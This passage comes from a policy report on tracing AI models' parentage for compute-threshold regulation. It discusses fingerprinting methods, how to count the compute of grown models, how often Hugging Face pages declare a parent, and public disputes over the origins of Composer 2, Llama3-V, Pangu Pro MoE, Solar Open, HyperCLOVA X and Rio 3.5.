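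*FNF*, which compares activity inside two models, covers SOLAR itself. In each model, it finds 64 groups of hidden units that tend to become active together, then correlates each group's activity with that of every group in the other model. The score is the highest of these 4,096 correlations. The table also gives the similarity measure that REEF uses.

| Pair | Relationship | *FNF* score | REEF's measure |
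|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and SOLAR 10.7B | Parent and grown model | 0.574 | 0.323 |
| Mistral 7B and Mistral 11B, a community-made model | Parent and grown model | 0.582 | 0.992 |
| SOLAR 10.7B and Mistral 11B | Two models grown from one parent | 0.796 | 0.332 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen1.5 7B | Same developer | 0.575 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and GLM4 9B | Different developers | 0.256 | 0.857 |

REEF's measure failed here, since it scored SOLAR and its parent as far less similar than two unrelated models. *FNF* separated the grown models from the unrelated pair, but SOLAR's score is almost the same as the score for two generations of Qwen. *FNF* counts those two as one family and offers no evidence that either inherited the other's weights. A regulator adding up compute needs to know whether one model inherited another's weights, and a developer's separately trained models may resemble each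 other too. The two grown models also resembled each other more than either resembled their parent, so picking the highest score would have identified the wrong parent.

No one appears to have published results from an output test on a model known to be grown. Nikolić and colleagues took their known pairs from Hugging Face pages that declare a model to be a fine-tuned version of another, and from models with very similar weights. Neither source is likely to include grown models. The test based on the order of training data should still work in principle, because copied weights carry traces of the small model's training data.

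### How much of the small model's compute to count

A regulator could add the small model's whole compute to the total, or only the compute that growth saved. The European Commission's clause on weight initialisation supports adding the whole compute. A stacked model contains some layers twice, but the training that produced them should count only once, as with a merge.

The second method estimates how much compute a model trained from scratch would have needed to perform as well. The table compares the two methods' results for invented cases, in FLOP.

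| Small model | Training after growth | Total with the small model's whole compute | Total with the compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 x 10^22 | 5 x 10^24 | 5.05 x 10^24 | About 10^25 |
| 3 x 10^24 | 3 x 10^24 | 6 x 10^24 | About 6 x 10^24 |
| 8 x 10^24 | 3 x 10^24 | 1.1 x 10^25 | Below 1.1 x 10^25 |

The first row follows an experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, in which grown models needed about half the usual compute although training the small model took only 1 per cent of the total. The saving in this row is about 100 times the small model's compute, so counting the whole small model barely changes the total. The other rows assume that Wang and colleagues' results for a fixed total hold at this scale. In the second row, growing the model gives about the same result as using the whole 6 x 10^24 to train one large model. In the third, the developer grew the model too late to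 get full value from the earlier training.

Pistillo and Villalobos identify two loopholes. A grown model can match a model above the threshold while using less compute, as in the first row. The compute used before and after growth can also fall under the threshold separately but exceed it together, as in the third. They expect the EU's cumulative total to close the second loophole but not the first. They propose a lower threshold for grown models of 5 x 10^24 FLOP in the EU, instead of 10^25, and 5 x 10^25 in the United States, instead of the 10^26 in the since-revoked executive order. To allow for savings of 76 per cent, they suggest regulators could lower these to 2 x 10^24 and 2 x 10^25.

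The lower EU threshold would cover the first row, with a total of 5.05 x 10^24. It would also cover the second, where the total already includes everything the developer gained from the small model, so the rule would count the benefit twice. A regulator could avoid this by using the lower threshold only when the small model accounts for a small share of the total. Pistillo and Villalobos also don't say what happens when a developer grows a model more than once, as Wang and colleagues did. Halving the threshold at each step would soon cover fairly ordinary models.

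A special threshold would give developers a reason to hide the growth step even when the small model took little compute to train. In the first row, the small model's 5 x 10^22 FLOP is below the 10^23 FLOP cutoff for reporting jobs in the EU that follows from Seferis and Fist's proportion, so job records might not reveal the growth step. A rule that every job must start from a seed or a registered checkpoint would still expose it, because the enlarged model's starting weights would come from neither.

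## Observed cases: how well declared parentage holds up in practice

Many developers already declare their models' parents voluntarily, which gives some idea of how far a verifier could trust an unchecked declaration. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, each model's page has a field where the uploader can name its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Several research groups have counted how often uploaders fill it in, and outsiders have publicly challenged a few developers' accounts of where a model came from.

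### How many models declare a parent

The largest count comes from *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covered all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026. Only 25.8 per cent carried information about the model's family. This information was missing for 54.3 per cent of the most-downloaded fifth of models and more than 88 per cent of rarely downloaded ones.

A model trained from random weights has no parent to declare, but Lan and colleagues estimate that 99.6 per cent of the models on the site in 2025 were fine-tuned. Most of the blank parent fields are therefore missing declarations. The Model Atlas, an earlier survey from 2025, found no documented parent for more than 60 per cent of models. The two surveys may define a declaration differently, so they don't prove that the problem is growing.

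Researchers can recover some of the missing links. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) traced models uploaded by 3 February 2026 by combining several metadata fields, because any single field could be incomplete. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models altered to stop them refusing requests, could not identify the original model for 6.3 per cent of its Hugging Face entries. Most of these entries were repackaged copies with custom names.

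A declared parent can also be wrong. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy the information from another model's page or edit it in ways that break the true lineage. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing weights, since counting filled-in fields can't show whether they are correct. Bin Adil and Aamir did this for 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent in reports or release notes. They compared each model's weights with those of eight candidate parents and identified the documented parent every time. But they chose these models because the documentation was good, so the result is weak evidence about the millions of others.

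Declarations of training data are also unreliable. Of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, studied those that at least one user had liked, plus their declared ancestors. The model pages named 12,514 different datasets, but the team could match only 10,193 of these to an actual dataset.

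### How deep the family trees go

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models and found some chains of nearly 40 generations. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) covered 109,211 models and found that most chains had no more than two generations after the original, although one reached 40.

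Both studies could follow only declared links. A missing declaration splits a long chain into two shorter ones, just as denying the link between B and C splits the model in the four-job example. Laufer and colleagues also treat different sizes of a model as separate families if each appears on the site as its own base model. A model that a developer had secretly grown from a smaller one would therefore look like the start of a new family.

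Documentation also gets thinner along a chain. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's description is, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and that in about 30 per cent of cases at least part of it was generated with software. About a third of all models had no description.

Most of these models are small fine-tuned versions, so a blank field usually leaves very little compute uncounted. A compute threshold covers far fewer models, and many of their developers keep the weights private. *Model Maps* (2026) suggests that these developers disclose the least. Its largest map, for AI2's open OLMo 3, contains 681 items and 1,351 links between them. Its maps of closed models are much smaller because their developers disclose fewer dependencies, and a larger share of the sources on those maps are unnamed.

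Public documents other than model pages can fill some of the gaps. Only 7.3 per cent of the links that *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* recovered relied on Hugging Face pages alone, so a verifier should check other sources too.

### Composer 2: a model name in a server's reply

In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without naming its parent model. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that a developer found an internal identifier in a reply from Cursor's service that referred to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the link, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer in future.

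In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot described Cursor's own work as continued pretraining and reinforcement learning with a lot of compute.

Cursor also gave a rare public estimate of how compute divides between a parent and a derived model. Its vice-president Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor later built Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint and attributed 85 per cent of that model's compute to additional training.

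| Model | Share from Kimi K2.5 | Share from Cursor's training | Cursor's training as a multiple of the parent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | About 25% | About 75% | About 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% | About 5.7 |

Even the lower multiple is nine times the one-third threshold at which the European Commission would normally treat a modifier as a provider. If Cursor calculated both percentages the same way, Composer 2.5 used about two-thirds more total compute than Composer 2.

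Cursor's Composer models would be a good test for weight fingerprints, because Composer 2 added about 300 per cent to its parent's training, while the largest known increase in the published tests was Llemma's 37.5 per cent. But Cursor offers Composer through its own product, so outsiders can't compare the weights or check the percentages.

### Llama3-V: a skill nobody else had

In an older case, from 2024, two Stanford students and a collaborator at the University of Southern California released Llama3-V, a model that can read images. Other developers accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. The case centered on an unusual ability that both models shared. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the models also had very similar code,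 with some variables renamed, and the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), including special symbols that were new in MiniCPM.

The Tsinghua team had trained its model to read ancient characters on bamboo slips, using scans it had labelled by hand and never published. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and it made the same mistakes. TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model* reports that Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the team, presented this as proof of copying. The unpublished data had in effect watermarked the model, though the team had not intended it to.

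The person who first raised the matter complained on Hugging Face that the Llama3-V authors had deleted the question and hidden their model's page. Yicai's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* reports that two of the three authors then apologised, saying that the third had written the code and had not responded when they asked him for the training code.

BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* also claims that the differences between the two models' weights looked like random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0014, as if someone had added noise to MiniCPM's weights. If MiniCPM's weights were about as large as those in Wang and colleagues' small model, around 0.034, the noise would be about 4 per cent of a typical weight, and the cosine similarity between the two models' weights would still be above 0.999.

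### Pangu Pro MoE: a correlation nobody settled

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, an anonymous account called HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that the model came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The account's author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica (Zhang, 2025).

The main evidence was the attention-weight fingerprint from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. The two models' fingerprints had a correlation of 0.927, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. HonestAGI also pointed to a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

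Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab acknowledged using other open-source code, which would explain the copyright line even if the models shared no weights.

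The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued over the 0.927 figure for days before anyone compared it with the values typical of unrelated models, and that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. The case remains unresolved. Pangu has five times as many weights as the supposed parent, so if it was derived from that model, it must also have been enlarged in some way, and weight fingerprints are less reliable after enlargement than after ordinary fine-tuning.

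### Two Korean cases: similar numbers, opposite outcomes

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B came from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reports that he based this on a cosine similarity of 96.8 per cent between the models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of numbers that rescale the values inside each layer. Upstage was competing in a government programme to build a Korean model from scratch and could have lost its place over the accusation.

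Upstage held a public meeting the next day. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, called the similarity a statistical illusion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. The arithmetic supports him. LayerNorm parameters tend to be positive numbers close to a common value, so two unrelated lists of them can look alike. If both lists have the same average and vary independently around it, their cosine similarity is about

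1 / (1 + r²)

where r is the standard deviation divided by the average. With r at 0.18, the similarity is already about 0.97.

At the meeting, Upstage also showed training logs and checkpoints as evidence that it had started from random weights. NewsSpace (2026) reports that Ko later apologised and accepted that the similarity alone was not enough to support his conclusion. According to Digital Today, Upstage had reused some open-source code for running the model, and it corrected the licence wording.

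Days later, developers compared the vision encoder of another competitor's model, Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, with that of a Qwen model from Alibaba. A vision encoder turns images into data the language model can use. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports a cosine similarity above 99.5 per cent and a Pearson correlation above 98.9 per cent between the two. The Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing them, so it would be near zero for two unrelated lists of the kind in the Upstage case. Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* reports that Naver acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder and its weights.

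### Rio 3.5: one of two parents declared

IplanRIO, the IT company of Rio de Janeiro's city government, released Rio 3.5 Open 397B in 2026. The model's description, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 as the parent model. On 14 June, another developer, Nex-AGI, alleged that Rio was a direct merge of about 60 per cent of its own model, Nex-N2-Pro, and 40 per cent of Qwen 3.5, with no sign of further training.

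AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) summarises the evidence. Rio's service used a hidden instruction telling the model that it was Rio. Nex-AGI removed the instruction and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers and Rio in none. A model that had merely been trained on Nex's answers might also call itself Nex, so the comparison of weights was the stronger evidence of a merge.

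IplanRIO then changed the description. In the new text, as quoted on Hacker News (2026), IplanRIO confirmed the merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen 3.5, apologised, and said it had uploaded the merged model by mistake instead of a later version trained by distillation. This does not explain why the first description left out Nex.

A survey of Hugging Face would have counted Rio as a model with a declared parent. The declaration was true but incomplete, and a regulator relying on it would have left out the compute Nex-AGI used for its own training. In the EU, that compute counts toward a merged model's total.

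### What settled each dispute

| Model | Main evidence | Developer's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V (2024) | Code, tokenizer and shared mistakes, with a later claim about weights | Two of three authors apologised | Settled by admission |
| Pangu Pro MoE (2025) | Weight statistics and a copyright line | Denied it | Unresolved |
| Solar Open 100B (2026) | Weight statistics | Denied it and showed training records | Accuser apologised |
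| HyperCLOVA X SEED (2026) | Weight statistics | Acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder | Settled by admission |
| Composer 2 (2026) | A model name in a server's reply | Confirmed it | Settled by admission |
| Rio 3.5 (2026) | Answers about its identity and weight statistics | Confirmed the merge and apologised | Settled by admission |

Weight statistics were used in five of the six disputes but settled none of them alone. They supported the correct conclusion for HyperCLOVA and Rio, and apparently for Llama3-V, but were misleading for Solar Open. None of the accounts mentions a neutral party repeating a fingerprint measurement. Four cases ended because the developer admitted the link, and a developer trying to avoid a compute threshold would have a strong reason not to admit one.

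Upstage's case is the most encouraging for a verifier because a developer with nothing to hide was able to produce training logs and checkpoints within a day, and they persuaded even the accuser. This was still far short of Shavit's design, since nobody had committed to the records beforehand and there is no report of anyone re-running the training. Leftover code proved little either way, since the copyright line in Pangu's code might have had as innocent an explanation as the code that Upstage reused.

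These cases can't show how often developers hide a parent, because they include only cases that somebody noticed. Outsiders could compare weights in five of them because the developers had published the models, and Composer 2 was discovered only through a leaked name. In every case, the alleged parent was a public model from another developer. A company that split a training run to stay under a threshold would start each job from its own unpublished checkpoint, so outsiders would have nothing to compare.

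None of these disputes concerned a compute total, and no regulator appears to have publicly asked any of these developers for a model's lineage. Cursor volunteered its percentages. The closest thing to an official requirement was the Korean programme's eligibility rule, which, according to Finejin, required teams to develop their models in Korea from design through pretraining and excluded models fine-tuned from foreign ones. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports that people in the Korean industry called for a scientific verification system after the Upstage dispute.

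A rule about foreign parents would also miss some of the information needed for a compute total. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes copying weights from the company's previous model into the new model's input and output layers. Both models are Korean, so the copying doesn't make the new one a derivative of a foreign model. But under the European Commission's guidelines, the reused weights would probably add the earlier model's training compute to the new model's total.
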